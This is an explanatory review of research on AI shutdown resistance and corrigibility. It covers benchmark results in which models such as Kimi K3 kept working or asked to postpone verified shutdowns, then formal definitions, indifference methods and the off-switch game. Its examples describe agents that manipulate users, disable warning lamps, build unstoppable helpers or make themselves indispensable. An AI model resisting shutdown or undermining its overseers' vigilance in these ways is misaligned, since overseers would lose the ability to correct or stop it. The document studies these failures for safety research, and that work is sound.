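| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

All the figures in the table come from Terminal-Bench 2. Without a signature check, Fable 5 would look like one of the more resistant models, but it complied every time it could verify the request. It also ignored all but one of the hidden requests, so its apparent resistance was probably mostly caution about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with most real requests but also stopped for most of the fake ones. If an experiment counted only failures to stop, Gemini 3.1 Pro would appear safer than Fable 5, even though anyone who could edit a file might be able to switch it off.

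Some models kept working after they had verified a request to stop. Biyani and colleagues report that these cases made up 61 per cent of the failures in the developer conversations, 25 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 11 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. They were less than 1 per cent of all responses in each dataset, but doubts about the sender's identity can't easily explain them. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix.

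Compliance also varied with the wording of the request. With signature checks available, models complied most often in all three datasets when told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. This message made finishing pointless, though it didn't tell the model to stop. On SWE-bench Verified, models complied least often when warned that they had nearly used up their text budget, even though the warning told them to terminate immediately. Kimi K3 responded to one such warning by trying to apply its fix before the budget ran out. Both results fit a drive to finish the task, but the messages differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. In the earlier runs without signature checks, models complied most often with a message about a human overseer's emergency halt.

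Biyani and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasons don't establish its underlying motivation. On SWE-bench Verified, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, 14 per cent described the work as nearly finished and 12 per cent put the task first. A model that has learned to keep working could produce any of these reasons.

The models could also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Two other language models judged how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. Their average estimate was 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for the developer conversations with the shutdown request included, about the same as the 0.81 they gave to records of real use. Models still sometimes failed to comply in the developer conversations, so the behaviour isn't confined to obviously artificial tests.

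These experiments answer part of Thorstad's complaint about relying on a single task, but their low failure rates support his doubts that resistance is widespread. Biyani and colleagues measured only how a model responds once a shutdown request arrives, so a model that persuaded its supervisor never to send one would count as fully compliant. The researchers blocked any commands the models proposed, and a model that agreed to stop didn't have to stay off.

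The experiments also tested only goals that came from the prompt or conversation. If a model resists shutdown because of such a goal, whoever sets the task can often reduce the resistance by cancelling the task or stating clearly that shutdown comes first. A goal acquired in training might survive both measures, and Biyani and colleagues propose running the same tests on models deliberately trained to have misaligned goals.

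## What corrigibility requires, stated in a causal model

A model that obeys every stop request it receives is still not corrigible if it persuades its supervisor never to send one. Researchers have tried to define what corrigibility requires beyond obedience, first in prose and then with causal influence diagrams.

### Four conditions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four things that they expect of a corrigible agent at the very least:

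1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

Tolerating shutdown, repairing the shutdown button and keeping new agents correctable are mainly matters of behaviour, which an observer could check. The ban on manipulation and deception concerns what the agent attempts, so an agent breaks it by lying even if nobody is fooled, but not by misleading its programmers through an honest mistake.

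Soares and colleagues care about attempts because they distrust restraints on an agent that still has a reason to deceive. If designers penalise deception, the agent gains by looking for ways to influence people that the penalty's definition of deception misses. They think code that runs such a search is dangerous even if the search fails. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. In their view, it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

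They therefore state their requirements mathematically, as conditions on the agent's utility function. The function must give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, but no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It must give the agent an incentive to build new agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal. In 2015 they knew of no utility function that met all these requirements.

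### The shutdown problem as a diagram

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start instead from what the agent does and how things turn out for the person in charge. Their shutdown problem is a causal influence diagram that contains this path:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The agent makes a decision D₁, which may affect the human's request H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. It then makes a second decision D₂, which may affect whether it shuts down, S, where S = 0 means that it has shut down. The outcome affects the human's utility U. A particular problem can include more variables and arrows.

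In earlier diagrams, the utility nodes showed what the agent was trying to maximise. Here U is the human's utility, and the agent may be pursuing something else. The agent counts as shut down only if any agents it has created have stopped too. Because D₂ and S are separate, the model covers an agent that decides to stop but can't, perhaps because it made copies of itself earlier, and a human who shuts the agent down whatever it decides. The human may follow any rule for making requests, including a foolish one.

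Carey and Everitt use the example of a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of its users value the conversation (L = 1) and half do not (L = 0). Left alone, users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they don't value the conversation, so H = L. The chatbot can manipulate them, which reverses the request, so H = 1 − L. It then decides whether to continue (S = 1) or stop (S = 0). The user's utility is

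U = S(2L − 1)

which is 1 if a valued conversation goes on, −1 if an unwanted one goes on, and 0 if the chatbot stops.

If the chatbot obeys its users without manipulating them, half of them get a utility of 1 and the other half get 0, for an average of 1/2. If it manipulates them and then obeys, only the users who dislike the conversation go on talking, and the average is −1/2. If it manipulates them and then does the opposite of what they ask, the two reversals cancel out, and the average is 1/2 again. Average utility therefore can't be used to distinguish the respectful chatbot from one that manipulates its users and disobeys them.

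### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define *shutdown instructability*, a behavioural variant of corrigibility that combines three conditions. The variable i stands for what the human knows when making the request.

- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone sets the request to "shut down", the agent shuts down.
- *Vigilance*: if E[U | i] < E[U | do(S = 0), i], then H = 0. The human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent go on would be worse in expectation than stopping it.
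- *Caution*: E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0. Stopping the agent does no harm on average, where 0 is a neutral level of utility.

All of these probabilities and averages assume that the agent follows its actual policy. Because obedience involves an intervention, the agent has to stop even for a request the human would never have made. *Weak shutdown instructability* covers only the requests the human does make. Biyani and colleagues' tests on software agents come close to measuring the stronger kind of obedience, because the researchers inserted the stop requests themselves.

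Vigilance is a property of the human, but a shutdown instructable agent must ensure with probability 1 that the human is vigilant. The same agent can therefore be shutdown instructable with one supervisor and not with another. A vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary.

To see why all three conditions are needed, suppose a hazard arises in the parcel robot's warehouse half the time. Running the robot is worth 10 to the supervisor when there is no hazard and −20 when there is one, and having it off is worth 0. A lamp warns the supervisor of hazards, and the supervisor requests shutdown whenever the lamp lights up.

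| What the robot does | Condition it breaks | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stops when asked and leaves the lamp alone | None | 5 |
| Ignores requests to stop | Obedience | −5 |
| Disconnects the lamp, so the supervisor assumes that all is well | Vigilance | −5 |
| Takes over the basement's flood pumps, so that stopping it would cost 50 | Caution | −5 |

The robot that disconnects the lamp would obey a shutdown request, but its supervisor doesn't notice that the lamp is dead and never sends one. A vigilant supervisor would notice and stop the robot at once, because running it without warnings is worth −5 on average. The robot that takes over the pumps would also obey, and its supervisor sees every hazard. But shutting this robot down would cause a flood, which is worth −50, while a hazard is worth −20, so the supervisor is right to leave it on. Carey and Everitt introduced caution to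 rule out robots that make themselves indispensable in this way.

### Why an instructable agent is beneficial

Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if the human's expected utility is at least 0, and they prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. Suppose the human could know something, i, that made letting the agent go on worse than stopping it. A vigilant human would then request shutdown and an obedient agent would comply. The actual outcome would be the same as stopping the agent, so it couldn't be worse. No such i can therefore arise, and whatever the human knows,

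E[U | i] ≥ E[U | do(S = 0), i]

Averaging over everything the human might know gives

E[U] ≥ E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0

where the last step is caution.

The proof assumes nothing about the agent's goals, its training or whether it maximises anything, but its guarantee is fairly weak. A cautious agent that always shuts itself down is beneficial in this sense. Because the result concerns averages, it also allows rare disasters if the agent does enough good the rest of the time.

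### What the definition leaves out

Obedience covers much of Soares and colleagues' list. An obedient agent has to preserve the mechanism by which a request shuts it down, and any agents it has built have to stop as well. The definition doesn't cover corrections other than shutdown, but Carey and Everitt think shutdown is probably the key to those too, since a system that is off is unlikely to resist further changes.

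The match with the ban on manipulation is looser. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by making threats, deceiving people or withholding information. They accept that it can manipulate people in other ways if it also does enough good. For instance, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

However, the formula allows more withholding of information than Carey and Everitt suggest. Suppose that hazards arise only one time in ten and the robot disconnects the lamp. Running is then worth 7 on average, so a supervisor who never requests shutdown counts as vigilant, and the robot is shutdown instructable. With the lamp connected, the supervisor would have stopped the robot during every hazard, and the average would have been 9. The robot has avoided those shutdowns by withholding information. *Corrigibility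 Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way of modifying an agent's goals, summarises the condition as keeping a human informed enough to request shutdown when that is beneficial. This summary is closer to what a designer would want than the formula, which requires only that the human chooses well given the information they still have.

The definition also ignores failed attempts, so a chatbot that tries to deceive its user and fails can still be shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a direct ban on such attempts would probably need a formal definition of intention, which Ward and colleagues have since proposed. They prefer a behavioural definition because researchers can test it without seeing inside the agent. But it doesn't exclude the system Soares and colleagues warned against, which looks for ways to resist and hasn't found one.

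### Stopping without being asked

Shutdown instructability requires somebody to watch the agent all the time, which may be impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore also consider agents that judge for themselves when to stop. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if it meets the following condition for everything the human might know:

if E[U | i] < E[U | do(S = 0), i], then P(S = 0 | i) = 1

In other words, the agent stops whenever continuing would be worse, whether or not anyone asks it to. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned. Almost the same proof as before shows that a policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial.

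A shutdown aligned agent doesn't have to obey anyone, though. The chatbot that manipulates its users and does the opposite of what they ask is shutdown aligned. It knows that its manipulation has reversed their requests, so when a user asks it to stop, it can infer that the user values the conversation and continue.

Carey and Everitt also prove that a shutdown aligned policy must be weakly shutdown instructable if the agent is cautious, doesn't always shut down, controls whether it shuts down, and is uncertain about what the human wants. Uncertain means roughly that when the human requests shutdown, or isn't vigilant, the agent can't rule out that stopping is better. If it kept running in either case, it would sometimes run when it should have stopped, so it wouldn't be shutdown aligned. It can therefore run only if it makes sure that the human can give an accurate instruction and then follows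 that instruction.

This result doesn't apply to the manipulative chatbot, because it can work out exactly what each user wants. An agent that is confident and right about what its user wants can be shutdown aligned without obeying anyone. But if it were equally confident and mistaken, it would behave the same way, and its user couldn't correct it.

### When people change their minds

Carey and Everitt credit Turner with the idea that we want corrigible agents because they are *non-obstructive*: if people came to want something different, having the agent on would still serve them at least as well as turning it off. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. To test these conjectures, Carey and Everitt keep the agent's policy fixed and change what the human wants, and possibly how the human behaves. A policy is non-obstructive for a set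 of such changes if, after each of them,

E[U] ≥ E[U | do(S = 0)]

Shutdown alignment doesn't ensure that an agent is non-obstructive. Suppose the chatbot's users come to want only to be obeyed, so that they get 1 when the chatbot does as they ask and −1 when it doesn't. The chatbot that manipulates and inverts always does the opposite of what they ask, so its average falls from 1/2 to −1. Shutting it down would give an average of 0, since half of the users are asking it to stop. The respectful chatbot would average 1.

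Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change to the human's utility that keeps the human vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. The proof that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction is short. The human's utility comes at the end of the causal path, so changing it doesn't affect how the agent responds to a request. The agent is still obedient and the human is still vigilant, so, as before, continuing is at least as good as stopping.

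The proof of the other direction takes an agent that might disobey in some situation and defines a human for whom disobedience would be so bad that turning the agent off would have been better. A similar construction works for an agent that allows a lapse in vigilance.

This theorem does not require caution. The robot that took over the flood pumps is obedient and its supervisor is vigilant, so the robot is non-obstructive. The supervisor gets −5, which is better than the −50 from stopping the robot.

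Carey and Everitt argue that the theorem justifies requiring obedience and vigilance with probability 1. It does if the guarantee has to hold for every possible human, including one who would suffer enormously from a single act of disobedience. For a particular human, an agent that is obedient and vigilant with slightly lower probability may do almost as well. If the robot ignored one request in a hundred, the supervisor's average utility would fall from 5 to 4.9.

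### Incentives and corrigible behaviour

An agent with no incentive to influence the shutdown request can still fail to be corrigible. Suppose the chatbot's window closes automatically when a user asks it to stop, and its reward depends only on how many compliments it gives in its opening message. No path runs from the request to the reward, so the chatbot has no instrumental control incentive on the request. But the compliments may keep users talking when they would be better off leaving, in which case vigilance fails. In an appendix, Carey and Everitt describe an agent that manipulates the human even though it was designed to be indifferent to the request. It obeys every request it gets, but the human's average utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutting the agent down.

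*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines the term *impact incentive* to cover an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence is a means to greater utility or only a side effect.

An agent with an incentive to influence the shutdown request can still behave corrigibly. Suppose there is no lamp in the warehouse, and the robot's reward equals the supervisor's utility. The robot can warn the supervisor about hazards, and without a warning the supervisor never requests shutdown. The robot's average reward is 5 if it warns and −5 if it stays silent, and the whole difference comes from the effect on the supervisor's requests. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the request, which leads it to keep the supervisor vigilant. If it also stops when asked, it is shutdown instructable.

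This robot breaks Soares and colleagues' rule that an agent should have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. The rule guards against an agent that benefits from being shut down and deliberately does harm so that someone will stop it. Caution gives some protection, because the harm usually remains after the agent has stopped. Thorstad drops the rule from his definition of the shutdown problem, because it may not be bad for an agent to invite shutdown if it would otherwise cause a catastrophe. He also defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because people may want different shutdown behaviour in different situations.

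The agent in the earlier button example is less reassuring. It gained by staying on but left its button alone because the penalty for disabling it was too large. It behaves corrigibly, but looking at incentives, as Soares and colleagues do, reveals a danger that a behavioural test would miss unless it also varied the penalty.

### Conditions that refer to human values

The formulas for vigilance and caution contain the human's true utility function, so designers would need to know that function to build these conditions directly into an agent. If they knew it, they could tell the agent to maximise it, and instructions would be much less useful. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this problem and note that corrigibility was supposed to protect people when designers get the utility function wrong.

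Carey and Everitt hope that designers can come close to meeting the conditions without fully knowing anyone's values. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, agents could learn to explain the consequences of their planned actions, and researchers could inspect an agent's internal workings for signs of lying. Designers could support caution by penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect that some of these methods won't ensure vigilance with probability 1. Testing is easier than design because testers can choose the human's utility function in a simulated task and calculate whether the conditions hold.

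The definition of obedience doesn't refer to values, but it does need a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for the parcel robot, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network, and useless for one that has handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt say that, ideally, a system would shut down by ceasing to influence the world and responsibly returning control to its user.

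Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that Carey and Everitt's approach is hard to use in practice because it assumes access to an explicit measure of human utility. Nayebi restates the three conditions in a one-round game in which an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or turn the assistant off. In this game, neither corrigibility in Soares and colleagues' sense nor benefit to the human implies the other. An assistant that waits honestly for a careless human's decision can do harm, and one that ignores its off switch can do good. This is consistent with Carey and Everitt's theorem, because shutdown instructability includes the human's vigilance and Soares and colleagues' conditions do not.

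Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution to show that the paper's proposed assistant benefits people, which brings back the reference to human utility. Caution is easier to satisfy in this game because the value of having the assistant off depends only on a state of the world that the assistant doesn't influence, so the assistant can't make itself indispensable.

Nayebi also proves that if someone may have tampered with an agent in an arbitrary way, no procedure can always determine whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Checking its behaviour over a fixed number of steps is still feasible.

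## Methods that remove the incentive to resist shutdown, compared

An agent that gets a reward of 10 whether it runs or is shut down gains nothing by disabling its shutdown button. But designers rarely know how much reward an agent would have received by running, and the right reward for shutdown depends on what the agent does beforehand. Some methods calculate this reward automatically, while others have the agent ignore its influence over the button. Another method gives the agent its user's goals and lets it treat a shutdown request as evidence about them. Carey and Everitt analysed several of these methods in their model of the shutdown problem, where a shutdown request can come between the agent's two decisions.

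### Utility indifference

Carey and Everitt trace utility indifference to Stuart Armstrong's work in 2010 and to Soares and colleagues. Designers write a normal reward for the task and a shutdown reward that applies when someone requests shutdown. In Carey and Everitt's analysis, the shutdown reward is 0 if the agent stops and a large penalty, −k, if it doesn't. If someone requests shutdown, the agent also receives a compensating payment:

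compensation = E[normal reward | no request] − E[shutdown reward | request]

Both averages depend on the agent's first decision. The payment gives the agent the same expected total whether or not a request comes, so it can't gain by making a request more or less likely. This removes its instrumental control incentive on the request.

Suppose the parcel robot can deliver 20 parcels in a shift. Hazards arise half the time and endanger people without slowing the robot. A lamp warns the supervisor, who then presses a button that cuts the robot's power. The penalty for failing to stop is 100 parcels. If the robot simply starts work, it gets 20 when nobody presses the button. When somebody does, it gets 0 for stopping and 20 in compensation. Disabling the button first reduces its reward by one parcel, to 19 in either case, so the robot does not disable it.

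The compensation also cancels the penalty for being impossible to stop. Suppose the robot can build a helper that nobody can switch off, which adds three parcels. If the supervisor requests shutdown, the helper keeps working and the robot incurs the penalty of 100. But its compensation is now 23 + 100 = 123, so it still ends up with 23. A helper with an off switch adds only two parcels, so the robot builds the helper that nobody can switch off.

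The robot makes its first decision as if nobody will ask it to stop. The compensation depends only on that decision, so when a request arrives, the penalty gives the robot a reason to shut itself down, but by then it can no longer stop the helper. Carey and Everitt, citing Soares and colleagues, add that such an agent need not maintain equipment it uses only during shutdown.

Planning as if no request will come can distort the agent's other beliefs too. If the supervisor requests shutdown whenever there is a hazard, an agent that assumes no request must also assume no hazard. The robot would then spend nothing protecting its parcels from hazards, even if hazards often destroyed them.

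Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable policy, which obeys the requests people actually make, under four assumptions:

- Whatever the agent does, the human might or might not request shutdown.
- Whatever the agent does, stopping it causes no harm on average.
- Any first decision that is best when nobody requests shutdown leaves the agent able to obey a request.
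- Any such decision also keeps the human vigilant.

The unstoppable helper violates the third assumption.

### Causal indifference

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, from 2016, replaces the compensation with two interventions on the request. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

E[normal reward | do(no request)] + E[shutdown reward | do(request)]

The agent evaluates each policy twice, as if someone had set the request first to "carry on" and then to "shut down". It therefore gains nothing by influencing the request, but it still has to prepare for both cases, because nothing offsets the penalty for being unprepared.

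| Robot's first decision | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Start work | 20 | 20 |
| Disable the button | 19 | −81 |
| Build a helper that nobody can stop | **23** | −77 |
| Build a helper with an off switch | 22 | **22** |
| Run its motor on the lamp's power | 21 | 21 |

The causally indifferent robot builds the helper with an off switch. It also has a reason to obey requests that the supervisor would never make in practice, because the intervention includes those requests too. It doesn't have to assume there will be no hazards, because setting the request from outside gives no evidence about them.

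Neither method protects the lamp. Diverting its power delivers one more parcel but leaves the supervisor unaware of most hazards. Both scores include the extra parcel but not the effect on the supervisor's requests, so either robot would divert the power if it could do that in addition to building a helper. If the lamp were already broken and repairing it cost a parcel, neither robot would repair it. The indifferent agent in Carey and Everitt's appendix fails in the same way, because manipulating the user raises its score under both methods.

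Causal indifference produces a fully shutdown instructable policy if at least one obedient policy exists and if, with a large enough penalty, every policy with the best score is cautious and keeps the human vigilant. The obedience assumption is much weaker than before, because the agent now looks for a first decision that lets it obey. The vigilance assumption is essentially the same, so the proof assumes the part of corrigibility that the method does nothing to bring about.

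### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to anything designers don't want an agent to use as a means to an end. The paper calls part of the environment *delicate* if it is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation and hard to write a good reward for. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical for designers to decide which beliefs a system should encourage. The program that computes an agent's reward is another, because an agent that altered the program could also remove any penalty for altering it.

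To score an action, we compare it with a default action. The delicate part takes the value it would have had under the default, while everything else responds to the action the agent is considering. In symbols, the score is

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

where a is the action, ā the default and Z the delicate part. This is the nested counterfactual from the parcel robot's first causal diagram, now used as an objective. If we treat whether the robot is running as delicate and carrying as the default, covering the button scores 18 and carrying a parcel 19, so the robot carries.

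The agent's objective no longer contains a path from its action through the delicate part to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues use the criterion for causal diagrams to prove that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that part. The actual environment still contains the path, so the agent may affect the delicate part by accident.

Designers also need to estimate what would have happened under the default. They can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or hold it at its present value. Current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function fixed, and the recommender that earns reward for clicks predicted from users' original opinions holds those opinions fixed. Farquhar and colleagues also treat one of Taylor's proposals as a special case. Experiments generally can't identify these effects over several steps, so designers need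 a simulator or further assumptions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the approach on an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but it is blocked by a person, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent does so. When the person's position is treated as delicate and held fixed, the short way always looks blocked, so the agent goes the long way.

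The researchers then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, for an average reward of 1.43. They argue that designers often want an agent to adapt like this. For shutdown, this flexibility is a weakness, because a robot that found its button already broken would have no reason to repair it or tell anyone. Soares and colleagues require an agent to do one or the other.

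The other experiment simulated a recommender system whose users gradually become more interested in whatever it shows them. Neural networks chose articles for ten types of user, and copies of the best networks periodically replaced the worst. This selection rewards networks that make their users more predictable. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their change, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations shifted preferences, and accurate ones shifted them faster because users saw the same topics more often.

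The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that an agent which isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do harm. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a user finds radicalising content the most interesting, so a recommender could radicalise them by choosing interesting content, even though it gains nothing from the change in their beliefs. The warehouse lamp raises the same problem. Even if we treated the supervisor's knowledge as delicate, the robot would still divert the lamp's power for the extra parcel.

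Farquhar and colleagues say stability is hard to prove. They think it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code of a reward function, or that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. A supervisor's attention seems less stable than either, since it can lapse even when no one is trying to distract the supervisor.

### The off-switch game

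An agent that cares about the hazards themselves would have a reason to keep the lamp working. This is the idea behind *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a human and a robot both aim to maximise the human's utility. The robot is uncertain what that utility is and learns about it from what the human does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this to shutdown. A robot is considering an action, and the human gets U if the action happens and 0 otherwise. The robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

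Suppose the human knows U and allows the action only when it is good for them. If the human switches the robot off, the action would have been harmful, so the robot loses nothing by its own standard. Waiting for the human to decide is therefore never worse than acting or switching itself off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it thinks one is much more likely.

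In a causal diagram, this method replaces the agent's reward with the human's utility and adds the human's preferences as a chance node that influences both the request and the utility. The agent can then learn about its own goal from the request, so it can have a response incentive on the request. Unlike indifference methods, which remove the benefit of influencing the request, this method gives the agent a reason to keep the request accurate and follow it.

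The result depends on the human's choice being informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the best of the robot's other options. An agent pursuing the human's utility would treat a random press as one more way for a good action to fail.

### How reliable the human has to be

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without permission is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A human who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e. They allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

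0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The same calculation with the robot 99 per cent confident gives a much stricter condition:

| Robot's choice | 60% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act without permission | 2 | 9.8 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 6 | 9.9 |
| Wait for a human who errs at rate e | 6 − 10e | 9.9 − 10e |
| Error rate below which waiting is better | 0.4 | 0.01 |

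When the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting is better for the robot than acting on its own best guess only if the human errs less often than that guess would. A robot that is certain therefore won't wait for anyone who might err. This is consistent with *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which shows that when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

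The condition is less strict when mistakes do more harm. If the bad outcome is worth −500 instead of −10, the robot that is 99 per cent confident expects 4.9 from acting and 9.9 − 14.9e from waiting, so it waits as long as the human errs less than about a third of the time. A robot that understands the stakes may therefore defer to a fairly unreliable person about a dangerous action but ignore the same person about a trivial one.

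Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

Waiting is more attractive to the robot when it is less certain of an action's value to the human and when the slope is steeper, meaning the human becomes more likely to allow an action more quickly as that value rises. Waiting is less attractive when the robot expects a large gain or loss and thinks the human will often make corrections, which are choices that overrule the robot's best guess.

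They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly certain what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Suppose the evidence justifies 99 per cent confidence, but the designers have fixed the robot's confidence at 60 per cent. If the human errs a tenth of the time, the robot waits and gets 8.9 on average, although acting would have given 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from adding uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a balance between a robot too certain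 to accept correction and one that asks too often to be useful.

Waiting must also carry no penalty for the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results depend on this. In the example with equal stakes, a robot that is 99 per cent confident gains only 0.1 by waiting, even if the human never errs. If the penalty for waiting is larger than that, the robot acts without waiting.

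The incentive to wait also weakens as the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what the human wants and then decide for itself.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that robots shouldn't always defer to people who behave irrationally. The toddler example supports this, and a system that refuses a harmful order may be doing what its designers want. But a robot that mistakes a sensible person for an irrational one is a problem for corrigibility.

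Carey and Everitt report that Carey showed in 2018 how an inaccurate *prior* (the robot's beliefs before it gets new evidence) can stop instructions from correcting the robot. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10 and not acting 0. The action is good only 60 per cent of the time, but the robot starts out 99 per cent sure that it is good and knows that its supervisor errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from waiting for the supervisor's decision, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for waiting. Even if the robot heard the supervisor say no before acting, it would still be about 84 per cent sure that the action was good.

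Carey and Everitt also describe an agent that manipulates a person and then tries to infer from the distorted instruction what the person originally wanted. The agent is unsure how manipulation affects the person, so it chooses the policy that suits the effect it considers more likely. The person's average utility is slightly above 2/3 if the agent guesses right and −2/3 if it guesses wrong. An agent that followed the person's instruction without manipulating them would give them an average of 2/3 in either case.

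In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent is provably shutdown aligned if it knows the human's preferences by the time it decides whether to stop, controls whether it shuts down, and knows what the human has observed, and if the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily. But the agent need not follow the human's instructions, because it already knows what the human wants.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a robot might not wait. One is that it might not value learning. The argument for waiting resembles a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. This theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally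 intractable in general, so a real agent has grounds to doubt that it will update correctly.

Designers could avoid building agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, but Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and may want AI systems to share their attitude. The problem with updating is harder to avoid, although the argument shows only that the agent would reject free information in some situations, not that such situations are common.

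Neth's other reason is that the human's answer may be misleading, because of a noisy connection, a lie or self-deception. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preferences. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

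In this case Rob still values learning. If it could hear Alice's answer and then choose freely, it would never expect to lose by listening. But with an error rate of 2 per cent, it would book regardless of her answer. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, a robot that waits must follow the human's decision, so waiting gives it information but removes some of its choices.

Defenders can reply that Rob is right not to ask, given what it believes. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior is reasonable, but says a good prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to specify as a good reward function. The off-switch game was supposed to make robots defer without designers having to get such details right. Designers could instead make Rob assume that people never give misleading answers. Neth thinks this may be infeasible and would handicap an agent in tasks that need an accurate model of people,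 such as the board game *Diplomacy*.

Defenders also reply that robots might still defer almost every time. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible and that misleading answers are common enough to make failures a serious possibility. The calculation with a loss of 500 supports the defenders, because a robot that recognises a possible catastrophe will defer to a much less reliable human. But the robot has to recognise the catastrophe first, and one that is confident and wrong has the least reason to wait, even though it is the one people most need to stop.

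### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

Garber and colleagues show that a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goal. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

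| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from being asked that the code is modern.

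The assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, or if it can send the user everything it has observed. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user knows only the first digit of the version number, but asks about only one of the two types of code when the user knows the whole number. Garber and colleagues also found cases where the assistant defers less when it has more messages to choose from, or when it has less information of its own.

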